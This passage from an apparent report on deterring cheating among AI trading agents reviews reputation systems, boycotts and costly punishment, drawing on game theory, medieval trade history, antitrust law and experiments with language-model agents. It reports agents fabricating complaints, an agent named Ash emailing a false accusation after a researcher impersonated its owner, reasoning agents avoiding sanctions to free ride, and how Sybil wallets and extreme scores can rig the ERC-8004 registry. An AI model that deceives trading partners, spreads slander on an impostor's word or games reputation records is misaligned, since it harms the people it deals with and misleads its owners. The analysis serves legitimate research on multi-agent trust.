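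Yang and colleagues propose a different penalty. If D is the complaint rate and r the seller's reputation, between 0 and 1, the seller's reputation falls by

s × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where s sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 0.075, excuses the complaints that an honest seller would get by mistake, and λ, about 3.6, makes up for the complaints that trusted sellers escape. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule.

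A careful liar can still invent some complaints by staying just below the threshold. The researchers calculated that such a liar would mislead about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common. The scheme stops working once complaints about cheats are barely more frequent than mistaken ones.

The penalty alone protected buyers mainly by sending fewer of them to low-rated liars, and it barely changed what the merchants wrote. Merchants became more honest only when the researchers used a short note, shown after a merchant's score had fallen, to tell it to watch its reputation and reconsider its behavior. When the note was kept in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Explaining in every round how lying would reduce sales was much less effective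 and left fabrication near 50%.

All four models are old, and newer ones may connect lost sales to their own cheating without help. The marketplace operator adjusts the ratings, which makes it partly an arbiter. But the result is still relevant to any reputation system, because losing sales deters cheating only if the agent or its owner knows that the cheating caused the loss.

### False praise

A record that no single marketplace controls may suit agents with different owners. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, offers such a record. Its identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file describing its services. Clients post scores in its reputation registry and label what each score measures, such as quality or uptime. A third registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work.

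In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected everything posted to the first two registries on three blockchains between the registries' launch in early 2026 and 13 May. They found no working deployment of the third registry.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
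| Scores with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers that look coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no scores after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry's only rule against self-promotion is that an agent's owner or operator cannot rate it. An owner can get around this by opening more wallets and posing as many satisfied customers, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

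Xiong and colleagues looked for such crowds by tracing which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer and grouping the reviewers that shared a source. Strangers might have funded their wallets from the same exchange, so a shared source does not prove coordination, and the percentages could be too high. However, the largest groups also reviewed many agents one after another with the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

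One perfect score was enough to raise the median rated agent's average above 90 out of 100. Such a score costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, where the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, 259 times as much. These sums are tiny so far, but they could grow. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer's agent that bases payments directly on such a score may risk any amount, because the registry doesn't limit how much is at stake.

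The ERC-8004 specification warns against averaging the scores of all reviewers and leaves each user to decide whose reviews to count. It predicts that services will emerge to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that none existed yet.

One proposal is to require every score to refer to a verifiable payment or task. This would help, although an owner could still use a second wallet to buy from its own agent and get back everything but the fees. Other proposals are to limit the combined influence of wallets with the same funder, and to make influence more expensive when more money depends on the score. Even a perfect score may not belong to the trader that earned it, because each identity is a transferable token and a cheat could buy one with a good history.

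### Slander

False criticism is just as easy to post in the same registry. The score field accepts very large negative numbers, so one false entry can outweigh all the honest ones. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 scores averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 would prevent this extreme case, but an agent with 20 scores averaging 98 would still fall below 90 after two zeros. Submitting those zeros on Base would cost an attacker about half a cent. If the median score were used, as Xiong and colleagues suggest, an attacker would need to control about half of the scores to move the result at will.

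Like any mistaken sanction, slander also weakens deterrence, since an honest agent that expects a bad record anyway has less to lose by cheating.

Language-model agents can spread slander. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave a group of agents email accounts and persistent memory, and invited twenty researchers to try to mislead them (*Agents of Chaos*). Shortly after the main two-week study, a researcher impersonated the owner of an agent named Ash, falsely told it that a certain person was trying to harm the owner and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its whole mailing list, and lab members were asking about the message within minutes. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but its account there was suspended for an unrelated reason.

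The same willingness to pass on information can be useful. Another agent in the study, Doug, noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to it and to a second agent, Mira, and warned Mira unprompted. Mira said it would refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no sign that it had saved this policy to its memory. Both episodes concerned people rather than traders. Each happened only once, so they are evidence of what agents can do, but not of how often they do it.

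The attackers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did worse than Ash's impersonator, probably because the agents they faced had dealt with some of the same partners and could check what they heard. Ash had nothing to check the story against, as is usual when an agent hears about a stranger. Asking another agent may not help, because a second report adds no evidence if it comes from the same source as the first. When someone claimed that the owner of Doug and Mira had lost control of his accounts, the two agents reassured each other that the claim was false. They were right, but both relied on a message from the Discord account in question.

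### Fear of reprisal

A victim that could give a truthful report may also keep quiet because the cheat can give it a bad report in return. Wolitzky describes how this happened on eBay, where buyers and sellers used to rate each other. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) studied transactions from 2006 and 2007 and found that the two ratings for a deal were highly correlated. The correlation alone is weak evidence of retaliation, since a deal that goes wrong can annoy both sides. Stronger evidence is that sellers disproportionately rated buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative.

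A buyer who expects a seller to retaliate against a bad review may say nothing, and future customers then see a better record than the seller deserves. In 2008 eBay switched to a system that rates only sellers, probably in response to such concerns.

Rating only one side would suit many purchases by software agents. When a buyer pays in advance and the payment is final, as with x402, the buyer has little opportunity to cheat but the seller has plenty. In the book swap both sides can cheat, so one-sided ratings would miss any cheating by the unrated side. A marketplace could instead withhold both ratings until both agents have submitted them, so that neither can base its rating on the other's. A seller that knows it cheated can still guess that it will get a bad rating.

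ERC-8004 has neither protection. Each score shows the wallet that posted it, and almost any wallet can rate any agent. If the unhappy customer is itself a registered agent, the seller can retaliate with a bad rating from a new wallet for less than a cent on the cheaper blockchains.

### Buyers that ignore what they know

Even accurate information deters nobody if buyers don't use it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied markets for expert services such as medical treatment or financial advice, in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem. An expensive treatment solved either kind, while a cheap one solved only small problems. In the least regulated version, a seller could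 provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

In half of these markets, buyers could recognise sellers from one round to the next. Each buyer knew only its own history and could not warn the others. But a buyer whose problem remained unsolved had paid for a treatment that earned it nothing, so it had good reason to try another seller.

The buyers mostly looked at prices. Once prices had fallen far enough, almost all of them bought, even from sellers that had been cheating them. When the researchers told sellers to maximise their own payoff, the sellers gave almost every buyer with a big problem the cheap treatment, whether or not buyers could recognise individual sellers. Being able to recognise sellers made the buyers in these markets worse off. Their combined income over the 16 rounds was $55, compared with $160 when sellers were anonymous, and they could have had $102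 by never buying.

When sellers had no stated objective, the effect reversed. Buyers earned $184 when they could recognise sellers and $103 when they could not. With recognition, the share of big problems that got the cheap treatment fell from nearly 100% to 87%, so most of the cheating continued.

Human subjects did somewhat better in a 2011 experiment with almost the same rules, though they weren't very good at punishing dishonest experts either. When buyers could recognise sellers, this kind of undertreatment fell from 73% to 64%, and overcharging fell from 79% to 62%.

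Everyone in the GPT-5.1 markets knew which round would be the last, so in theory reputation should have made no difference. The human subjects did not follow that theory, and the buyer agents did not follow it consistently either, since they kept buying at a loss. Newer models may buy more carefully, but for now an owner would be unwise to assume that a purchasing agent will drop a cheating seller just because it has the seller's record. The owner may need to give the agent an explicit rule for when to stop buying.

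## Refusing to trade with cheats

Exclusion deters cheating only if traders refuse even profitable-looking deals with known cheats, which the GPT-5.1 buyers failed to do.

In the book swap, an agent that nobody will trade with keeps its own book and gets 1 per round instead of the 2 it would get from an honest swap. Partial exclusion hurts it much less, because it can go on cheating the traders that still accept it. Suppose a share f of traders refuse known cheats and the rest deal with anyone, and let δ be the chance that an agent gets to trade again. At δ = 0.8, an agent that is always honest can expect a total of 10, and one that always cheats can expect 15 − 8f. Honesty is therefore the better policy only if at least 62.5% of traders refuse. As δ approaches 1, the required share falls towards one half, which is also the share of partners that had to know about the cheating in Nowak and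 Sigmund's condition.

### Why a trader would turn down a good deal

Refusing to trade with a cheat may cost a trader nothing, even though a boycott seems to require each trader to give up a profit for the benefit of everyone else. The economic historian Avner Greif found a reason for this in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), a study of the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants who operated across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Old Cairo could save himself a voyage by having a representative in Palermo sell his goods, but the representative could report a lower price than he got and pocket the difference.

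In Greif's model, a merchant keeps a representative honest by paying him enough that he would rather keep the job than steal the goods. The pay required depends on his other prospects. Suppose the goods are worth 100 to a thief, and income next season is worth 0.8 times as much to the representative as income now. After each season, a job has a one-in-four chance of ending for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as a shift in trade routes. Representatives can always find another job, except for known cheats, whom no merchant will hire.

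A representative with a clean record who earns 20 a season can expect 20/(1 − 0.8) = 100 from staying honest, so 20 is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat needs more because he will not find another job when this one ends. The next season therefore counts for only 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 to him, and he needs 40 a season to make honesty worth 100. Since the representative with the clean record costs half as much, a merchant has reason to hire him over the cheat even if the merchant cares only about his own profit.

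In *The Maghribi traders*, a later defence of this work, Greif (2012) points out that past cheating need not reveal a bad character, and that nobody has to punish a merchant who hires a cheat. The refusal to hire cheats depends on what merchants expect of one another. If they all expected known cheats to find new work at once, a cheat would cost no more to hire than anyone else, and merchants he had not cheated would have no reason to refuse him. Every representative would then have to be paid 100 a season, the full value of the goods, and the trade would not be worthwhile.

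The argument also applies to a software seller if future profits influence its behavior. A seller that most buyers refuse has less to lose by cheating the next buyer, so a careful buyer would want a large discount or go elsewhere. If the seller's program cheats regardless of its prospects, the buyer has a simpler reason to refuse.

### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

Historians know the Maghribi traders mainly from letters and other papers that survived in a Cairo synagogue's storeroom for discarded writings. Most of Greif's direct evidence that traders punished cheats collectively comes from five cases in these papers. In one, from 1055, Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem complained that everybody was accusing him of taking a Maghribi elder's money. Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with Abūn.

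Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reject this reading. Abūn's letter does not say that the elder was a trader, and it mentions a debt to the authorities and an accusation made in a court. They also argue that the Maghribis used Jewish and Muslim courts and formed partnerships with outsiders, whom a Maghribi boycott could not have disciplined. News also travelled so slowly that two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Accusations were often disputed, and traders had a reason to make false claims if a cheat could return by compensating his victim.

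Greif replied that the word translated as "court" could mean any place where people gathered, and that the money probably belonged to the estate of a Maghribi trader. News did not have to reach everyone, as long as a merchant could ask about a man before hiring him. Greif had never denied that the Maghribis used courts, but he counted only four disputes over representatives in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts in his critics' sources. His earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, attributes most of the critics' examples of court use to settling dead traders' estates.

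In another of the five cases, a merchant in Old Cairo repeatedly appealed to a court against his representative in Tunisia, without success. He then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what the man had done. The representative wrote that people had turned hostile and that those who owed him money were conspiring not to pay. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute this to a separate debt dispute, while Greif thinks the two disputes were the same.

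The two sides disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests. In the published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, finds that the business community did use reputation as a group, though not quite as Greif described, and Goldberg's (2012) book describes merchants using both gossip and the law. The five contested cases are weak evidence that a community-wide boycott sustained Mediterranean trade, but better evidence that a trader could lose his partners over a bad reputation, even an undeserved one. Abūn, for example, cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network, according to earlier research by Goldberg that Greif quotes.

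Greif also thinks that courts supported the boycotts by making misconduct public and helping to define what counted as cheating. Software agents might therefore benefit from a tribunal even if it could not enforce its rulings, because the rulings would help them agree on whom to refuse to trade with.

### Boycotts that are tempting to break

Exclusion is harder when the cheat controls something valuable. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) considered medieval rulers who could seize foreign merchants' goods. Suppose each merchant carries goods worth 10 and pays the ruler 1 per season in tax. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, a ruler who robs a merchant gains 10 and loses only 4 in future taxes if the victim alone stays away, but he loses 400 if a hundred merchants do.

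But each merchant has a reason to break the boycott. As trade falls, the taxes of the few merchants who still come matter more to the ruler, so he has more reason to treat them well. A merchant who returns early can trade safely while his rivals stay at home. If enough merchants see this, the boycott collapses, and a ruler who expects it to collapse has little reason to fear it. Greif and colleagues argue that merchant guilds solved the problem by coordinating the boycott and punishing members who broke it. Rulers benefited too, because merchants were more willing to visit a city whose ruler had something to lose by robbing them.

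As more merchants join the boycott, a dishonest representative therefore becomes riskier to hire, but a dishonest ruler becomes safer to visit. A small software seller with an anonymous wallet probably resembles the representative. A large computing platform resembles the ruler, and could offer excellent terms to the first customers to return.

Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) argue in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that guilds needed to restrict who could join, but did not need to enforce the boycott among their members. Their revised account, *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (2018), points out that merchants historically demanded compensation for seized goods. It shows in a formal model that such demands can make the boycott self-enforcing, so that no merchant gains by breaking it. If they are right, a group of software agents might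 do better to announce what a cheating platform must repay than to threaten its own members.

A group that refuses to trade with an ordinary member also loses that member's contribution. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, show that the threat of expulsion can still sustain cooperation. Unlike the retaliation between two traders described earlier, it can do so even when the number of rounds is finite.

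### How long exclusion should last

*Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that permanent exclusion, which looks like the strongest deterrent, can backfire by giving victims a reason to keep quiet.

In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol trade in pairs that meet at random times, and only the two traders in a pair see what happens between them. They can reveal or hide past dealings but cannot invent any. Each pair chooses the size of its deal, a. An honest deal earns each trader a, while cheating an honest partner earns a + a², so the temptation to cheat grows faster than the size of the deal. The weight of the future is λ/r, where λ is how often a pair meets and r is how quickly the traders discount later income. Setting λ/r to 4 gives the future the same weight as δ = 0.8 did in the book swap.

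If only victims retaliate, traders can stay honest in deals up to size 4. At that size, a cheat gains an extra 16 and loses future deals worth 4 × 4 = 16. If Carol automatically learned that Ann had cheated Bob, and both then refused to trade with Ann forever, Ann would lose two partners and the limit would rise to 8. With word of mouth, Ann may reach Carol before Bob does and cheat her as well, which lowers the limit to about 5.2.

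Even 5.2 is too high if Bob can choose whether to tell others that he was cheated. Suppose Ann has cheated him and he meets Carol, who doesn't know. If he tells her, neither of them will trade with Ann again. Bob and Carol can then trade only with each other, so they must limit themselves to deals of size 4, which are worth 20 to Bob in total. If he says nothing, Carol will agree to a deal of size 5.2, and he can gain about 33 by cheating her. Bob does better by staying silent and cheating at every size above 4, so permanent exclusion supports no more trade than retaliation by victims alone.

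Bob's future business with Ann helped keep him honest with Carol, and permanently excluding Ann destroys that incentive. If Ann will eventually be back, Bob has a reason to stay in good standing until then. Ali and Miller prove that temporary exclusion does strictly better than permanent exclusion when r < 2λ(n − 3), where n is the number of traders. When λ/r is 4, four traders are enough to meet this condition.

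The timing of forgiveness also matters. In Ali and Miller's proof, each cheat returns at a separate random moment. If all cheats returned together, as in Ellison's amnesties, the scheme would work no better than retaliation by victims. Bob would be forgiven for cheating Carol at the same moment as for cheating Ann, so cheating Carol would lose him none of his later business with Ann. They also describe a version for three traders in which a cheat earns forgiveness by keeping its side of a deal while its partner does not, much as a cheat makes amends to a tit-for-tat partner.

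Better records can remove the need for forgiveness. If traders publicly registered every meeting before they dealt, Carol would notice if Bob hid one, and permanent exclusion would work again. However, the records must also prove what happened at the meeting. If they prove only that Ann and Bob met, both would rather claim that the deal went well. Stablecoin payments on a public blockchain have this weakness, because the blockchain records only the payment.

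Who performs first also affects whether traders report cheating honestly. In Ali and Miller's *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (2022), honest reporting survives only at low volumes of trade if both sides can gain by cheating, but the need for honest reports doesn't limit trade if only one side can. Payment in advance, as under x402, leaves only the seller able to cheat, which makes a buyer's complaints more believable.

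### Language models that choose their partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system of language-model agents. After each encounter, an agent scores its partner between −1 and 1 and decides whether to keep it as a future partner. The agent also tracks its own reputation and may gossip to others, which can then drop a partner they have dealt with before.

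Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini played three games, five times each. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Without either | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The rise from 0.19 to 0.85 comes from the energy game, in which residents decide whether to join a scheme to reduce electricity use. This game is the least relevant of the three to trade, because a resident that others avoid still benefits from the lower demand. The investment game is closer to trade, since it is a trust game in which one agent first promises how it will split the returns.

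Snapshots of the networks show cooperative agents forming clusters and leaving out those with low reputations. No version of the experiment gave agents reputations without also letting them cut links, so it is hard to tell how much this exclusion contributed to cooperation. Some agents may have behaved better because the system kept reminding them of their own reputation. Half of the agents in the prisoner's dilemma also had instructions to be altruistic, so cooperators had suitable partners from the start. Zhu and colleagues criticise RepuNet for relying on altruistic agents, which a market of self-interested traders may lack.

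Gossip made little difference, and about 90% of it in the energy game was positive. In a group of twenty, agents can learn a lot from their own encounters. A market with thousands of sellers would probably depend more on warnings from strangers, but these agents seldom gave warnings. Ren and colleagues found similar gains in the prisoner's dilemma with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but newer models have since replaced all three models.

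### Other customers and new arrivals

A trader whom the Maghribis boycotted might still have found Muslim partners, and a boycotted software agent can move to another marketplace. Refusing to trade with any agent that has no record would stop a cheat from returning under a new name, but it would also exclude honest newcomers.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose graded exclusion for platforms whose agents collude. At the mildest level, a colluding agent can still trade under closer scrutiny, but only with a few partners or in a restricted market. The next level removes it for a fixed period, and only severe or repeated offences lead to a permanent ban. A marketplace could also use the mildest level for newcomers, limiting them to small deals until they have more to lose by cheating.

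The World Bank already varies how long it bars contractors. In examples from Idowu and colleagues, it barred one firm for two years and another for four and a half over collusion and other misconduct. Because the Bank is a large buyer, it can impose a real loss without persuading anyone else to join the ban.

Permanent bans are especially harsh on honest agents that trade quickly. If one deal in a hundred leads to a mistaken complaint, and a single complaint is enough for a permanent ban, an honest agent that closes a deal a minute will be banned after 100 minutes on average. Idowu and colleagues also warn that overly aggressive sanctions can discourage agents from legitimate cooperation.

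### Sellers that nobody can afford to refuse

Some cheats are too useful to exclude. A data provider might offer a service worth 10 a day to each customer but secretly withhold data worth 1 of that. A customer that leaves to punish the loss of 1 gives up the remaining 9. The provider might stop cheating if enough customers left together, but each would prefer that the others leave, and the provider can win back waverers with a discount.

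A dominant provider can refuse to trade with a small customer much more easily than the customer can refuse to trade with it. The provider loses little revenue, while the customer may have no other provider to turn to. The customer may therefore tolerate some cheating and hesitate to report it.

### When a boycott breaks competition law

Joint refusals to trade can also be illegal. In the United States, a single firm is largely free to choose whom it deals with, a principle the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). Agreements between firms to refuse to trade with someone receive much closer scrutiny.

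*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) concerned a boycott much like those in the merchant guild model. Dress designers and manufacturers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Their guild ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke the boycott. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was unlawful and would have been unjustified even if copying had been illegal. Proof that the target cheated may therefore not be a defence.

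The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), in which a buying cooperative had expelled a member. It did not treat every such expulsion as automatically illegal, and considered whether the group had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete. European Union law also prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition, which can include collective boycotts.

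An owner therefore faces less legal risk if their agent reads public complaints and makes its own decision than if it promises competitors that it will refuse a particular seller. The risk of a shared blocklist falls somewhere in between, and is higher if every participant has to follow the list. Legal risk also tends to grow with the boycott's share of the market, but a boycott with only a small share leaves the cheat with plenty of other customers.

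## Paying to punish a cheat

One customer does a cheat little harm by refusing to trade, but may be able to hurt it far more by spending money. A buyer's agent that received a worthless dataset could pay $1 for an independent test of the seller's files and publish the result, which might cost the seller $3 in sales. This is called costly punishment, and many experiments use the same ratio, with the punisher paying 1 unit for every 3 the target loses.

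In the book swap, the cheat ends up with 3 and its victim with 0. If the victim then spends 1 to take 3 from the cheat, the cheat has 0 left, which is worse than the 2 it would have got by keeping its side of the deal. The loss from punishment, L, is 3 and the gain from cheating, G, is 1, so p × L > G whenever the chance of punishment, p, is above one in three, even if the two agents will never trade again.

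Punishing the cheat lowers the victim's payoff from 0 to −1. In a one-off deal the victim gets nothing in return, so a cheat has little to fear from a victim that cares only about its owner's money.

Punishment is also wasteful, because spending 1 to take away 3 destroys 4 in total. An honest swap is worth 4 to the two owners together and a one-sided swap is worth 3, so preventing a cheat saves 1. Each act of punishment therefore has to prevent more than four later cheats before the traders gain as a group.

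### Leaving the cost to someone else

Suppose ten agents buy from the same seller, and one punishment would stop it from cheating. Punishing costs 1 and saves each buyer 0.5. The buyers together would save 5, but the one that pays would lose 0.5 overall, so nobody pays. This is second-order free riding, which means benefiting from the punishment of cheats while leaving others to pay for it.

If the punishment saved each buyer 2, a buyer that paid for it alone would gain 1, but one that waited would gain 2 if another buyer paid. When the buyers cannot coordinate, they are in equilibrium if each sees a 50% chance that another will pay. Punishment then becomes less likely as the number of buyers grows. With two buyers, each pays half the time, and nobody pays in 25% of cases. With ten, each pays only about 7% of the time, and nobody pays in 46% of cases.

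Traders could also punish those who fail to punish, but somebody has to pay for that too. If A cheats and B does nothing, C must spend money to punish B, and C would rather leave it to D. This problem shrinks when the threat of punishment works, because hardly anyone cheats and so punishers rarely have to spend anything. But an agent that would never punish then does as well as the rest, and such agents can spread until cheating is profitable again. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes the same weakness in simple reputation systems, where agents that help everybody do as well as agents that refuse to help cheats, as long as nobody cheats.

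### People who pay anyway

People punish far more than this reasoning predicts. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put subjects in groups of four and gave each subject 20 tokens per round to keep or put into a group project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group gained 0.6 overall. Everyone knew the game would last ten rounds.

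In one version, members saw each other's contributions and could then assign punishment points. Each point reduced the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4, and ten cost 30. Before punishment, a free rider among three full contributors earned 44 tokens, while each contributor earned 24. If each contributor spent 4 tokens on punishing the free rider, it would keep 4.4 tokens.

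Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while the researchers reshuffled others after every round so that the same four people were very unlikely to meet again. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of subjects contributed nothing in the last round. With punishment, average contributions remained between 50% and 95% of the available tokens, and 82.5% of subjects in the groups that stayed together contributed everything in the last round.

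Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders, and suggest that such emotions make the threat credible. A software agent would need some substitute for anger. Its owner could program it to punish at a loss, or a language model might have learned to do so from human writing.

Punishing may not benefit the punisher, though. In 2008 Anna Dreber and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a third option of paying 1 to take 4 from their partner. The option increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the players who earned the most tended not to use it. Punishing may not have caused the lower earnings, since players with worse partners also had more reason to punish. But owners who choose agents by their earnings, as in CoopEval's simulation, might end up dropping the ones that punish.

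### Punishing those who contributed

People do not always punish the free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same project game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, in groups that stayed together. Each punishment point cost 1 token and took 3 from the target. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, differed enormously:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
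|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions rose detectably in 11 of the 16 cities. In the other five, the researchers found no significant change.

The main difference between the cities was how often students punished someone who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It occurred in every city, and contributions were lower where it was more common (rank correlation −0.90). In some cities, students punished high contributors as harshly as free riders, so the punishment gave nobody a reason to contribute.

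Revenge is a likely motive for antisocial punishment, because students spent more on it after others had punished them in the previous round. They did not know who had punished them, but they had obvious reason to suspect the high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some people wanted to get ahead of the others, which they could do by spending 1 token to remove 3 of a rival's. Competing sellers would also want to get ahead, which would give them a motive to punish an honest rival.

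Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. A comparison of sixteen groups of students cannot show what caused this. But the finding is worrying for markets without an arbiter, because private punishment may work worst where people have nothing else to rely on.

### A fund that punishes for everyone

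Traders could instead pay into a common fund that punishes cheats on their behalf. Karl Sigmund and colleagues modelled such funds in 2010. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the model's predictions on groups of five people. Each player could put €0.50 into a project, which multiplied the money by 3.1 and shared it among everyone taking part. A player could also stay out and collect a safe €0.40.

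With individual punishment, players first saw who had free ridden and could then pay €0.50 per free rider to fine each of them €1. With the fund, before seeing the contributions, players had to decide whether to pay a €0.50 tax for a "police". Every free rider then lost €1 for each player who had paid the tax. Individual punishers therefore spent nothing when everyone contributed, while the fund's supporters paid the same amount in every round.

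Few people paid for the fund when it was the only form of punishment and non-payers suffered no penalty. More paid when the rules also fined players who contributed to the project but did not pay for punishment. Under these rules, in groups that could use either the fund or individual punishment, most players chose the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and individual punishment almost disappeared. According to *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, simulations by Perc had a similar result, with a fund surviving only if those who didn't pay for it also faced sanctions.

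The fund was very expensive. If everyone contributed and nobody paid the tax, each player would earn €1.05 per round. If everyone also paid the tax, each would earn €0.55, not much more than by staying out. In the groups that had only the fund, the fines for non-payers reduced average earnings by about a third. Sigmund's model had predicted this loss of efficiency in exchange for stability.

Traulsen and colleagues deliberately made the stable arrangement inefficient to find out whether people preferred stability or efficiency. A real fund could be much cheaper, since one investigator could serve thousands of software agents. A marketplace could collect the money as a small fee on each trade and turn away agents that refuse to pay, so nobody would have to decide separately whether to punish non-payers. But somebody would have to hold the money and decide which agents had cheated. The more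 agents accept those decisions, the more the fund resembles the shared arbiter that the market lacked.

### Language models with a choice of rules

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose whether to join a group with sanctions. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds, each joining one of two groups every round. Both groups had a project that multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them among the group's members. In one group, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other, with each token raising another member's payoff by 1 or lowering it by 3. The other group had no sanctions.

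Agents could see what everyone had done in the last five rounds, but under labels that changed each round, so no agent could build a reputation or target the same agent across rounds. The prompts gave them no goal. Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed all 20 of their tokens, and 40 if nobody contributed.

The researchers counted contributions of 5 tokens or fewer as free riding. The last four columns below are averages over all rounds. The first five models are the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

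| Model | Contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
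| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |

The agents running on o1-mini usually picked the group in which nobody could punish them, and contributed less and less. One of them reasoned that without sanctions the best strategy was to contribute nothing. A market that lets its members choose their own rules has the same problem, because the agents most likely to cheat have the most reason to avoid sanctions.

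Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can undermine cooperation. Their evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because they mostly compare different models. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, although free riding was also highest at the highest reasoning setting. In the gossip experiment described earlier, the most cooperative setup was DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning switched on. All the models in the table are also old by now.

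Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the 2006 experiment that this one copied gave 1.66 punishments per reward. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore doubt that the models understand deterrence. But five of the nine models never free rode, so their agents had much less to punish.

A better test is whether contributions depended on the threat of punishment. The researchers reran the game with Llama 3.3, once with each punishment taking 1 token from its target instead of 3, and again with the punisher paying 3 tokens instead of 1. Llama contributed 18.8 and 18.5 tokens, almost the same as before. These were single runs, but they suggest that Llama would have contributed with or without a serious threat. An owner could not conclude from them that sanctions would keep a less cooperative agent honest.

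Punishment also lowered the earnings of some models that used it. Each token contributed earns the agents a net 0.6 tokens, so the contributions of o3-mini at high effort should have brought each agent about 47.5 tokens per round. They earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so the missing 10 or so must have gone on punishment.

### Punishing the wrong target

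Some language models also punish cooperators, as some of Herrmann's students did, but without the students' apparent motive. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six Qwen 2.5 models play Herrmann and colleagues' game, again in groups of four with 1:3 punishment. (A level-k player thinks a fixed number of steps ahead about what others will do.) The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

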